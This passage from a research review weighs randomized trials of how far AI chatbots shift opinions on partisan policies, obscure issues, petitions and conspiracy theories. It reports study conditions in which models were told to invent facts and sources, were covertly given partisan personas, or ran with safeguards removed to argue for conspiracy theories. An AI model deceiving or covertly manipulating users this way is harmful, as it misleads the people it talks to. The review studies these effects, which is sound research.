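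Chen and colleagues' 2026 trials used newer models and had 19,145 participants across two studies. In the second study, the AI always argued against the participant's own view, and 6,157 people had to take a side on college fees or the minimum wage. The table gives the extra share of people who ended up on the AI's side relative to the comparison group, averaged over both issues.

| Model | AI argues for the policy (Democratic position) | AI argues against it (Republican position) |
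|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.262 | 0.118 |
| GPT-5 | 0.209 | 0.119 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.207 | 0.095 |
| Grok 4 | 0.169 | 0.079 |

Every model moved people in both directions, but about twice as many toward the Democratic position. The models always argued against each participant's existing view of a policy. Because the direction was not assigned at random, the difference doesn't show that Democratic positions are easier to argue for. The models may argue better for liberal positions, or the participants with conservative views may have been more open to persuasion. People with conservative views who take surveys on Prolific may also differ from other conservatives.

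The gap may also come mostly from the immigration claim. When Chen and colleagues averaged the two directions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the standard error was 0.121 on immigration and 0.014 on the minimum wage. Their method gives a larger standard error when the averaged results disagree, so the two directions must have differed widely on immigration and much less on the minimum wage. A general advantage for Democratic positions should have produced more similar gaps on the two issues.

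The way the researchers counted persuasion could widen the gap further. Everyone started out disagreeing with the AI's position and counted as persuaded only if they switched sides. People with mild views need a smaller shift to switch than people with strong views. If most opponents of the college-fee policy were mild and most of its supporters were committed, the AI would win over more opponents than supporters even if everyone's views shifted by the same amount.

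### AI against political consultants

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested written messages on three polarized issues: whether vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, whether US elections are rigged, and whether deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. They recruited 4,955 Americans, balanced between Democrats and Republicans. Professional political consultants wrote some of the messages. GPT-4 wrote the others, either plainly or while imitating the language and beliefs of one of the parties.

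Plain GPT-4 messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points out of 100 when they argued for a claim and by 2.4 when they argued against it. The AI's lead was concentrated on right-leaning positions. When GPT-4 imitated the reader's own party, its lead over the consultants was as follows (a minus sign means that the consultants did better):

| Issue | Right-leaning message | Left-leaning message |
|---|---|---|
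| Rigged elections | 6.7 | −1.6 |
| Deportations | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Vaccine mandates | 5.9 | 1.2 |

None of the differences on left-leaning messages was statistically significant, and two of the three favored the consultants. These results can't be compared directly with the 2026 trials, where the AI moved more people toward Democratic positions, because a lead over consultants depends on how well the consultants wrote. Either the model wrote unusually good right-leaning messages or the consultants wrote weak ones, and GPT-4's lead doesn't show which positions readers found easier to accept.

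Messages that imitated the reader's own party were 1.2 points more persuasive than plain messages when they argued for a claim and 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against one, but neither difference was statistically significant. On some issues, imitating the reader's own party was more persuasive than imitating the other party, for example by 4.3 points when the message argued that elections are rigged. The trial provides little evidence about party cues, though, because the messages contained no overt ones and participants identified the intended party correctly only 46% of the time.

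### How much of the difference comes from the claims?

An AI moved Americans by about 1.4 points on their choice of president, 9 points on immigration policy and 11 points on psychedelics. The effect was smallest on the most familiar topic, but the trials differed in much more than their claims, so the claims may not explain the differences in effect.

Canada, Poland and the United States differ in polarization, the number of competing parties, and how much voters already know about the candidates. A referee in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* raised the first two differences and suggested that study design might also explain part of the gap between their results. One trial per country is too few to separate these explanations.

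The Massachusetts trial at least took place in the same country and year as the US presidential one, but its 11-point figure leaves out everyone with an extreme view, while the presidential average includes them. Strong supporters of legal psychedelics moved by 5.6 points (interval 2.3 to 8.9) when the AI argued against them. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points toward Harris, which is within that range. The 14.8-point shift among strong opponents of psychedelics is harder to reconcile with the presidential result, although that estimate comes from only 99 people.

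A candidate's rating also depends on issues the conversation didn't cover. If an AI changes someone's view of a candidate's health policy by 20 points, and health policy makes up a fifth of her choice, her preference moves by only 4 points. The conversations about the psychedelics ballot measure covered everything participants were rating. This difference could explain some of the gap between the presidential race and the ballot measure, but it can't explain why Canadians and Poles moved further than Americans, because all three groups rated candidates.

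Differences between AI models may also matter. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models in Canada, but the intervals were wide enough to allow differences of 6 points or more.

The college-fee claim gives clearer evidence, because the same researchers tested it twice. In the 2025 trials by Chen and colleagues, the AI raised the share of people who supported the claim by about 13 percentage points, the same as the human video. In the first study of the 2026 trials, newer models raised it by 20 points, while a human video raised it by 13.5. So the AI's effect grew by about 7 points with no change to the claim, which is as large as the difference between the college-fee and minimum-wage claims within the 2026 study.

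The models may not account for all of this increase, because the researchers also changed the instructions and the chatbots wrote far more. Their median output rose from 258 to 614 words per conversation. Still, the increase shows how misleading comparisons across trials can be. Someone who compared the 2025 result for college fees (13 points) with the 2026 result for the minimum wage (13.6 points) would wrongly conclude that opinions on the two claims are equally easy to change.

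These trials show that people can change their minds about partisan claims, as Americans did on immigration and the minimum wage, including many who started on the other side. The evidence that entrenchment makes views harder to change is weaker and rests heavily on one US presidential race. No trial here randomly assigned people to entrenched and unentrenched claims while holding everything else constant, though trials that used the same models on many issues come closer.

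Researchers could also test pretreatment on a single claim by asking participants which arguments they already know, then randomly assigning the AI to use either familiar or unfamiliar ones. If people simply hold firm views, both kinds of argument should have little effect. Unfamiliar arguments should move them more if the AI has little effect because people already know the usual arguments.

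## Unfamiliar and low-salience claims

Many researchers avoid entrenched partisan claims and test claims that few people have thought about. One example is the claim that every US state should offer covenant marriage, a marriage license that requires counseling beforehand and makes divorce harder. An AI may easily move ratings on such a claim, but this doesn't always mean that participants changed their minds, because some may simply have learned what covenant marriage is.

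A claim can be familiar and still have low salience. Nearly all Americans know the penny, for example, but most probably don't think much about whether it should stay in circulation.

### Why researchers choose these claims

People usually hold weak views on unfamiliar claims, so the updating rule from the previous section predicts larger shifts, which should make it easier to tell AI systems apart. Suppose two AIs argue for a position of 90 to people who start at 50, and people find the first AI more reliable (a message SD of 20) than the second (30). People with firm views (a prior SD of 5) shift by 2.4 and 1.1 points, a gap of 1.3. People with weak views (a prior SD of 20) shift by 20 and 12.3 points, a gap of 7.7.

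Unfamiliar claims also tend to come without party cues. If no party leader has mentioned a claim, participants can't rely on their party's position, and they probably haven't heard the AI's arguments from a campaign. Some researchers also hope to do less lasting harm by choosing minor topics, and a few invent claims for this purpose.

In an early example from 2024, Anthropic chose less polarized issues for a persuasion study because it expected people's views on them to be less settled. Each of the 28 topics had a supporting and an opposing claim, for a total of 56, including the claim that the government should regulate emotional AI companions. The study had 3,832 participants and compared arguments by human writers with arguments by five Claude models, all long since superseded.

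Newer generations of Claude wrote more persuasive arguments. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over the best model, Claude 3 Opus, was not statistically significant. Although the topics were chosen because opinions on them were expected to be easier to change, most participants kept their first rating or raised it by one step on the seven-step scale. Anthropic suggested that people may have stayed close to their first answer because they had just given it. Its study included no polarized topics, so it could not test whether opinions on the 28 topics were easier to change than opinions on polarized ones.

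### What the freezing point of water can show

Ratings barely moved in Anthropic's control with indisputable facts. This is useful evidence against the worry that participants simply raise or lower their ratings to match whatever text they read. If they did, their agreement with the claim about the freezing point would have fallen, as it started near the top of the scale and had ample room to drop.

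It is much easier for participants to give the answer they think the researchers want when they have no view on the topic. Someone can move from 4 to 5 on the regulation of AI companions without contradicting anything she believes, but to say that water may not freeze at 0°C she has to deny something she knows. The control claim about water therefore can't show how much of the movement on the 56 claims came from participants guessing what the researchers wanted.

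The spread of the changes would be a better measure of random noise than the average change. If some participants click at random both times, their rises and falls cancel out, and the average stays near zero however many of them there are.

The control was also narrower than the main study because it used only arguments written by Claude 2. The result therefore doesn't show how people would have responded to Claude 3 Opus's arguments.

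### Answers from people who have no opinion

Many people who are asked to rate a claim about covenant marriage will pick a number even if they have never heard of covenant marriage. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. In the 1960s he studied interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On some issues, many of them changed their answers as if at random.

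Suppose 40% of participants have no view on a claim and pick a random number from 0 to 100, averaging 50. After talking to an AI that argues for the claim, they average 70. The other 60% have real opinions and rise by 5 points. The average belief change is 11 points, and 8 of those points come from people who had no belief to change. Subtracting the change in a comparison group doesn't remove those 8 points, because its members without opinions pick new random numbers and average 50 again, so the estimated effect is still 11 points.

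The AI caused the 11-point effect, since these people formed a view because of the conversation. But this is a different effect from persuading someone who disagreed, and a trial that reports only the average can't separate the two.

Non-attitudes also weaken the argument that obscure claims make AI systems easier to compare. Random answers lower r, the correlation between repeated ratings. If r is 0.9 on a familiar claim and 0.6 on an obscure one with the same spread of ratings, individual changes have four times the variance on the obscure claim. The gap between two AIs must then be twice as large for a trial of the same size to detect it. In the example with two AIs, the gap grew almost sixfold, so the obscure claim would still be the better choice, but by less than the raw shifts suggest. A low r also worsens regression to the mean when researchers select participants by their first rating.

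Researchers can reduce these problems by offering a "don't know" option, asking what participants know about the topic, or having them rate the claim twice before the conversation. They can also give some participants a neutral description of the topic and no argument. With invented numbers:

| Group | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation | 50 | 52 | +2 |
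| Neutral description of the topic | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| AI argues for the claim | 50 | 66 | +16 |

The AI's total effect is 14 points, but people would have moved 8 points after just learning what the claim was about, so the argument added 6.

### A neutral chatbot that moved opinions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats about obscure US policies. They chose obscure topics so that few participants would have strong opinions beforehand, and because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. Each participant was asked about one policy that conservatives usually support and one that liberals usually support. The conservative policy was either covenant marriage or unilateralism (acting alone in foreign affairs). The liberal policy was either laws that allow more multifamily housing or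 keeping the Lacey Act of 1900, which combats illegal trade in wildlife and plants.

Participants then asked a chatbot, GPT-3.5, about each topic. Hidden instructions made it respond as a radical left-wing Democrat, a radical right-wing Republican or a neutral citizen. The table compares each partisan version with the neutral one. Positive coefficients mean a more conservative shift, and a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of such a shift by about 2.7.

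| Policy usually supported by | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | −0.85 | 0.98 |
| Conservatives | Republicans | −0.79 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Liberals | Democrats | 0.01 (not significant) | 1.44 |
| Liberals | Republicans | 0.20 (not significant) | 1.42 |

The liberal chatbot had no detectable effect on the policies that liberals usually support. Fisher and colleagues conclude that this was a ceiling effect, because the neutral chatbot had already raised support among both Democrats and Republicans and left the liberal version little room to do more. To explain the Republicans' support, they suggest that a conservative who learns about the Lacey Act may like its criminal penalties, and that on obscure issues no party leader has told her to think otherwise. On the policies that conservatives usually support, the neutral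 chatbot moved Republicans toward support and Democrats toward opposition, as one would expect if people were learning what the policy was and applying their existing values.

Support for these policies rose in the neutral group, which also makes the conservative chatbot's coefficients of 1.44 and 1.42 harder to interpret. They would be the same whether the chatbot lowered support or only kept it from rising.

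The rating scale may have contributed to the movement. Before the conversation, participants could answer "I don't know enough to say", which the researchers coded as 0, between mild disagreement (−1) and mild agreement (+1). They removed this option after the conversation, so everyone who had chosen it had to move by at least one point. Moving from "I don't know enough to say" to "agree" counted as a change of 2, the same as moving from mild disagreement to mild agreement, though only the second is a change of sides. If people tend to agree with a statement when they have to choose, removing the option would by itself raise support for all four policies, although it can't explain why Democrats turned against the conservative ones.

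One of the published conversations seems to show a clear example of a non-attitude. A Republican participant agreed with expanding multifamily zoning, then asked the chatbot what multifamily zoning meant. The conservative chatbot raised concerns about traffic, property values and strain on local infrastructure, and the participant ended at "strongly disagree".

Between 25% and 47% of participants, depending on party and type of policy, reported at least some prior knowledge of the topic. When Fisher and colleagues excluded them, the results were broadly similar, except that the liberal chatbot no longer had a significant effect on Republicans' views of the conservative policies, perhaps because the group was smaller.

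### Deference to the only source

Participants may also accept what an AI tells them about an unfamiliar topic because they have nothing to compare it with. In Fisher's trial, participants used the chatbot as a reference work. 81% of opening questions asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion. About 54% of those who talked to a partisan version noticed its bias, but the researchers found no significant evidence that noticing it protected them. This is consistent with deference, because people who know their only source is slanted still have no other source. It is also consistent with ordinary persuasion by good arguments, and the trial was probably too small to detect modest protection.

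Anthropic tried four instructions for writing arguments, and the arguments were most persuasive overall when the instruction let the model make up facts and sources. People can't easily spot an invented statistic about an unfamiliar topic such as the ethics of space exploration.

Trials could separate deference from persuasion by varying the argument while keeping the source the same. If a chatbot that only states its conclusion changes people's beliefs as much as one that gives reasons, deference is the more likely explanation. Researchers could also give half the participants a second source, such as an encyclopedia article, and check whether the AI's effect shrinks.

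The chatbots in Fisher's trial also influenced decisions about familiar subjects. The same participants divided a city budget between police, schools, welfare and veterans. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average, and Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised it by 5.0. A budget share can't be compared directly with a rating of agreement, so these results don't show whether the chatbots had more influence on familiar or unfamiliar topics.

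### Does the same AI do better on weaker opinions?

Trials that use one procedure on several kinds of claim offer better evidence than comparisons between trials. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 Americans to topics on which prior opinions were weak, medium or strong. Participants debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. In some debates the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

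The researchers started with 60 candidate topics and had people rate each for agreement, knowledge and ease of debate. They dropped the 10 topics with the most one-sided answers, then the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 by how far answers lay from neutral on average:

strength of a topic = average of |3 − rating|, on a scale from 1 to 5

The ten weakest topics included whether to keep the penny, the middle ten included the use of animals in research, and the ten strongest included race in college admissions. Despite its name, this formula measures extremity rather than attitude strength. The researchers also excluded topics that seemed too technical, such as the Senate filibuster, so their weakest group contains nothing as obscure as the Lacey Act.

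When GPT-4 had personal details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such details (95% interval 26% to 161%). This advantage stayed strong on topics where opinions were weak or medium. On topics where opinions were strong, it was 64% and no longer significant (interval −15% to 216%).

This result fits the expected pattern but supports it only weakly. The interval for strong opinions easily includes the overall figure of 81%, so the AI's advantage may have been just as large in that group. Splitting the trial also left each group with only a third of the data, which made significance harder to reach. In the analysis that Salvi and colleagues originally planned, GPT-4 with personal details had a significant advantage in all three groups. The figures also compare GPT-4 with human opponents, so if strong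 opinions made people resist both equally, the AI's advantage would stay the same even though participants' opinions shifted less.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier working paper on the first 820 participants, looked at which people changed their rating at all. The group a topic belonged to, out of three, made almost no difference, and the groups matched very poorly with how extreme participants' own opinions were. Knowledge of the topic mattered more. For each extra point in a topic's average knowledge score, on a scale from 1 to 5, the odds that a participant's rating changed fell by 73% (interval 35% to 89%). If 60% of people changed their rating on one topic, this would predict about 29% on a topic that scored one point higher.

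The expected pattern is clearer here, but the outcome counts changes in either direction. Non-attitudes could produce the same result, because people with no real opinion would change their answers more often even if their opponent did not influence them. The knowledge scores also cover only 30 topics, which differ in many other ways.

How much participants had already thought about the topic, a more direct measure of salience, had a smaller and uncertain association. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with 11% lower odds of a change, with an interval from 22% lower to 2% higher. People who started with a moderate opinion had 73% higher odds of changing than people who started neutral, so a neutral first rating does not reliably indicate that someone is easy to persuade.

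### Petitions on issues of higher salience

The 2026 trials reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested persuasion on real British petitions, in two studies with 14,779 people. Each study used eight issues. For the second, the researchers kept six issues, two of which already had high salience, and added economic inequality and care for children with disabilities, which surveys had identified as among the country's most important problems. Four of the eight issues in the second study therefore had high salience.

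Talking to a persuading AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and by 19.7 in the second, which added salient issues. If salience protected people from persuasion, the added issues should have lowered the effect, other things being equal. But the second study also used newer models and mostly used instructions designed to get people to act. The instruction to provide facts about the issue appeared in both studies, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 to 16 points. The newer models could explain that rise, since the instruction was the same.

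The overall effect in the second study held up when the researchers left out any one issue, but this check can't rule out a difference between salient and obscure issues. If the effect were 25 points on four issues and 15 on the other four, the average would be 20, and dropping one of the stronger issues would only lower it to 19.3. Estimating the effect separately for each group would test for a difference directly, though with four issues per group the result would still be uncertain.

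These trials only weakly support the expected pattern. The best evidence for it is the link between knowledge and stable answers in the debate trial, but that link may reflect random answers rather than persuasion. Neither trial gives good reason to assume that people are much harder to persuade on salient issues.

### Do the shifts last, and do they matter?

Anthropic, Fisher and colleagues, and Salvi and colleagues all measured opinions soon after the argument or conversation, so their trials can't show whether the shifts lasted. The shifts may not last, because a view formed in ten minutes is easy to change. Under the updating rule, someone who moves from 50 to 70 after one message would return to 50 after an equally strong message for the other side. She may also forget the conversation. But on an obscure issue she may never hear the other side, so her new view could last.

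Whether a shift in opinion matters depends largely on when the issue becomes public. If a zoning law goes to a vote while few people are paying attention, a small shift among those who vote could matter. If parties take up the issue first, their cues and arguments may outweigh what an AI told people a year earlier. A follow-up survey should therefore ask participants for their current view and what they have heard about the topic since the trial.

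Even a lasting change in ratings may not change what people do. In the petition trials, attitudes changed more in conditions where participants reported learning more, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 15 conditions of the first study and 0.85 across the eight strategies of the second. The correlations between reported learning and signing the petition were −0.15 and −0.16. In the second study, the instruction to provide facts about the issue was among the most effective at changing attitudes but had the smallest effect on signing.

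People probably change their ratings of an unfamiliar claim largely because they learn about it, so trials on such claims may shift ratings without leading to much action. The extra signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the petition, and an obscure cause has fewer supporters. However, this inference rests on differences between models and instructions, and the trials did not compare unfamiliar claims with familiar ones. In the first study, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on action was 0.05, but with only fifteen conditions the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible.

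### Would the same models lead on contested claims?

If a company uses obscure claims only to find out which of its models is most persuasive, it matters less whether the size of the effect carries over to contested topics. The ranking could still change, though. A model can do well on an unfamiliar topic by supplying many facts, or by inventing them. Participants know more of the facts about a contested topic and have objections ready, so a model that answers objections well might persuade them more.

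The broad trend seems to carry over. Anthropic's newer models were more persuasive on its less polarized topics, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar advantage for larger models across 19 systems and a politically balanced set of 707 issues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts that gain at about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. However, a newer model is not necessarily a larger one, and agreement on the trend doesn't mean that two models of similar ability would rank in the same order across topics.

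Comparing models across separate studies won't settle whether they rank the same from one claim to another. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant differences between model families in their meta-analysis, but they had only five estimates for GPT-3 models, four for GPT-4 models and three for Claude 3 models. The 2026 trial by Chen and colleagues is more informative because four models argued about the same two claims. The models ranked in the same order on both, except that GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 switched places. Both claims were contested, though, so the trial doesn't test whether a ranking on obscure claims would hold.

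A direct test would run the same models on obscure and contested claims in one trial, and it would need many people. Suppose one model leads another by 4 points on obscure claims and by 2 on contested ones, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 1,000 people in each of the four combinations of model and claim type, the standard error of the 2-point difference between the leads is about 1.3, so the trial would probably miss it. The trial would need about 3,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the effects also vary from claim to claim.

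## Dialogues for and against conspiracy theories

Most of the claims so far have concerned policies or candidates, so trials on them can't measure a truth advantage. Conspiracy theories, by contrast, explain an event as the work of powerful people plotting in secret, and such a plot either happened or didn't. Ample evidence contradicts many of the best-known theories, such as the one that NASA staged the moon landings. An AI can argue against a theory like this, which researchers call debunking, or for it, which some call bunking.

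### Talking believers out of a theory

The best-known trials tested only debunking. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers dropped anyone who gave a rating below 50, which left 2,190 believers across two studies.

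About 60% of the believers then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons for believing the theory and instructed to talk them out of it. The comparison group chatted with the same model about American healthcare, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. The conversations averaged a little over eight minutes.

In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who heard the case against their theory than in the comparison group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). People who heard the case against their theory lost about 20% of their initial belief in both studies. In the first, 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group.

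Participants in the first study rated their belief again after ten days and after two months, and showed no detectable return toward their old belief. About 14% didn't complete the follow-ups. Even if all of them had gone back to their first rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The AI had less effect on people who rated their theory as more important to their view of the world. Among those who gave the highest rating, the effect was 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4). We would expect this if firm attitudes resist persuasion, and it is more direct evidence than a comparison between different issues because the model and procedure were the same for everyone.

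### Why these trials can't measure a truth advantage

Costello and colleagues named as a key open question whether AI argues more persuasively for true content or for false. Their AI argued only against conspiracy theories, nearly all of which were false. No participant heard an AI argue for a false theory, so the study could not show whether an equally capable AI doing so would have moved people by 5 points or by 25.

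Adding a bunking group wouldn't have solved the problem, because the participants already believed the theories. In a later trial with a similar design, believers started at 82 out of 100 on average, so their belief could fall by 82 points but rise by only 18. They would also have already known many of the arguments for their theory. If bunking had raised belief by 4 points and debunking had lowered it by 15, the apparent truth advantage of 11 points could have come entirely from the limited room to rise and familiarity with the arguments.

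About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. GPT-4 Turbo still had instructions to argue against it, so these participants accidentally heard an argument for a false conclusion. Their belief in the theory rose by 6.5 points relative to the comparison group, but the interval was wide (−39 to 52). The difference from the effect on everyone else was 20.6 points (8.0 to 33.1).

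This apparently large truth advantage comes from 1.2% of the sample, about 26 people, some of whom were in the comparison group. The model may also have refused to deny a documented fact, in which case these people never heard a real argument for the false side.

### Other labels, other theories

Several teams with overlapping members have since repeated the debunking trial with changes. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted in most of them. The effect seemed to come mostly from relevant facts and evidence.

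Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, which many took to mean a human. The label made no significant difference.

In the same study, people who had no conspiracy theory to offer described another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in these other claims fell by 5. The model and instructions were the same, so the kind of false claim may matter a good deal. But participants sorted themselves into the two groups, and people who believe conspiracy theories may differ from people who don't. There was also no control group, since everyone talked to an AI that argued against their belief, so some of each fall could be regression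 to the mean.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tested only theories about COVID-19 and did find an effect of the label. Participants who thought they were debating a human changed their beliefs nearly twice as much as those who knew it was an AI. The researchers suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots, especially on health. However, they removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group. Controlling for gender, the only measured difference between the people removed and those kept, didn't change the result. But if participants who were unconvinced by the arguments were also more likely to suspect a machine, removing them would make the human label look more effective than it was.

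In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,224 people who believed at least one of six such theories and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue against their belief. Another group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than this warning did, so knowing that the researchers disapproved doesn't fully explain the drop.

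Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran trials within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

| Theories discussed | Fall in belief relative to an unrelated or neutral comparison group |
|---|---|
| Any theory, first study of 2024 | 16.8 |
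| Any theory, second study of 2024 | 12.3 |
| Antisemitic theories | 13.1 |
| COVID-19, partner presented as an AI | 7.9 |
| COVID-19, partner presented as a human | 13.8 |
| Attempted assassination of Trump | 7.0 |
| Assassination of Kirk | 7.5 |

The last two effects are roughly half the size of those for older theories. A shortage of facts probably doesn't fully explain the difference. After the attempt on Trump's life, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model's replies relied less on evidence and more on advice to wait for it. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the model's arguments in that trial were much like those against older theories, yet the effect was hardly any larger. People may have held firmer views on such a heavily covered event, and the participants and models also differed from those in the earlier trials.

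Claims about unfolding events are a poor choice for measuring a truth advantage. A week after a shooting, for example, researchers often can't be certain which accounts are false.

The theories also differ in how much of the effect lasted. In the trial on antisemitic theories, the debunked group's belief fell from 82 to 67 and was back at 70 a month later, so about 80% of the fall remained. But Rabb and colleagues estimate that only 49% of the effect remained relative to the comparison group, whose belief also fell over the month. They attribute most of the loss to regression to the mean in that group.

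Conversations about one theory can also change belief in others. In the first study of 2024, average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by 3.1 points after debunking and rose by 1.6 in the comparison group. The assassination trials gave more mixed results. People whose theories about the attempt on Trump had been debunked by the AI were less likely to suspect a hidden truth behind a second attempt two months later, but debunking theories about Kirk had no detectable effect on belief in a conspiracy behind a later attack on a church. Because belief can shift in this way, a second conspiracy theory is a poor choice for an untouched comparison claim with the same participants.

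### Recruiting people who are unsure

To compare debunking with bunking (arguing for a conspiracy theory), researchers need people whom an AI could move either way, so the 2026 bunking trials recruited people who were unsure about a theory. The four studies included 3,996 Americans. The first two, with 1,092 and 814 participants, compare the two directions most directly.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and gave reasons for believing it and for doubting it. An LLM checked whether the answer expressed ambivalence. Anyone who seemed to firmly accept or reject the theory, or who named something that wasn't a conspiracy theory, got feedback and one more try. An AI then restated the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 to 100. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 continued, and the software randomly assigned them to an AI that argued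 for the theory or one that argued against it.

Suppose a trial without this screen debunked believers, whose belief fell from 80 to 65, and bunked skeptics, whose belief rose from 20 to 28. Debunking would seem to work better by 7 points. But the skeptics may trust chatbots less, know more of the counterarguments, or have named less plausible theories. Any of these differences could produce the gap even if truth made no difference.

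With the screen, both groups contain the same mix of people and theories, because participants are randomly assigned to hear one side. Everyone can move at least 25 points in either direction. Someone who rates a theory at 50 finds it and its denial equally plausible, as a fair measure of truth advantage requires.

The match is imperfect because initial ratings in the first study averaged slightly above the midpoint, but it is far closer than any trial with believers could get.

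### Similar averages in both directions

The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. Both versions have since been superseded. In both studies, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. The figures below show average movement toward the AI's side. The last column is the debunking figure minus the bunking figure, assuming the theories were false.

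| Study | Bunking | Debunking | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| 2, standard model | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The changes in a later study of the series imply a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the same holds here, the 95% interval for the truth advantage runs from about −4.1 to 1.1 points in the first study and from −2.0 to 4.0 in the second. Pooling the two gives an estimate of −0.4, with an interval from −2.4 to 1.5. So if the design is sound, an advantage of 5 points for the true side is very unlikely, but one of 1 point is quite possible.

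This applies to an AI that is willing and permitted to lie. When the AI had to make accurate statements in the third study, bunking (arguing for a conspiracy theory) lost most of its effect, while debunking (arguing against one) stayed effective. In the fourth study, one newer model mostly refused to bunk.

In the first study, the average shifts were about equal, but 16% of debunked participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of bunked participants. The remaining bunked participants must therefore have moved further on average than the remaining debunked ones. If every large shift were 45 points, for example, the remaining debunked participants would have moved by about 6 points on average and the remaining bunked participants by about 11.

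Large shifts in belief matter more if people act on a theory only once they are nearly certain of it, or give it up only once they are nearly certain it is false. Debunking produced more of these shifts in all four studies. Average shifts matter more if the concern is a general drift of public opinion toward falsehoods, and the averages show no advantage for debunking.

### Which theories moved people most

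The researchers also pooled all four studies and sorted the theories into 18 topics, leaving about 47% of participants' descriptions in a mixed group. For each topic they estimated the swing, which is how much higher belief ends up after bunking than after debunking:

swing = bunking effect + debunking effect

The overall swing in the first study was 25.7 points, the sum of 13.6 in one direction and 12.1 in the other. By topic, it ranged from 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51, a US air base featured in many UFO stories, to 38.7 for the theory that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. If the two directions were equally strong, beliefs moved about 9 points each way on Area 51 and 19 on the attacks.

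So researchers testing only the inside-job theory would have reported an AI about twice as persuasive as researchers testing only Area 51. Neither could have learned anything about truth advantage from the swing alone, because a swing of 38.7 points could come from about 19 points in each direction or from about 30 in one direction and 9 in the other.

Some of this range is probably chance. The 18 topics averaged about 118 people each, or 59 per direction. With a standard deviation of 22 points, simple averages from groups of that size would differ by about 15 points between the highest and lowest topic even if the true swing were the same for all 18, compared with the observed range of 20 points. This comparison is rough because the study used a machine-learning method that may smooth out some of the noise, but the true range is likely narrower than reported.

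The participants also chose their own theories, so part of the range may come from differences between the people who picked each one. Participants varied widely, with an estimated swing of 17.5 points in the quarter who seemed hardest to move and 39.1 in the quarter who seemed easiest. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while political identification was not reliably associated with how far people moved.

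The 2024 trials provide little evidence that the AI's effect on belief differs greatly between theories. The effect didn't vary significantly across 12 types of theory, and the AI reduced belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election by 10.6 points, even though that theory is far more partisan than most. But the AI only argued against the theories, and only with people who believed them, so the trials couldn't show whether some theories are unusually easy to promote.

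### No untreated group

Every group in the bunking trials received persuasion, so nobody knows how far ratings would have drifted without it. This hardly affects the swing, because drift cancels when researchers combine the two directions.

It doesn't cancel in the truth advantage, because an upward drift raises the bunking figure and lowers the debunking figure by the same amount:

true advantage = measured advantage + 2 × drift toward the theory

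An upward drift of 2 points would turn the first study's −1.5 into 2.5, and a downward drift of 2 points would turn it into −5.5. A drift this small is plausible. In the 2024 trials, belief in the comparison groups fell by about 1% of its starting level in one study and 3% in the other, while in the COVID-19 trial it rose by 0.8 points. Those people were believers, so we can't assume that people who are unsure would drift by the same amount. An untreated group of the same kind of participants would have shown how large the drift was, but it would have required a larger sample.

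### People who can't tell

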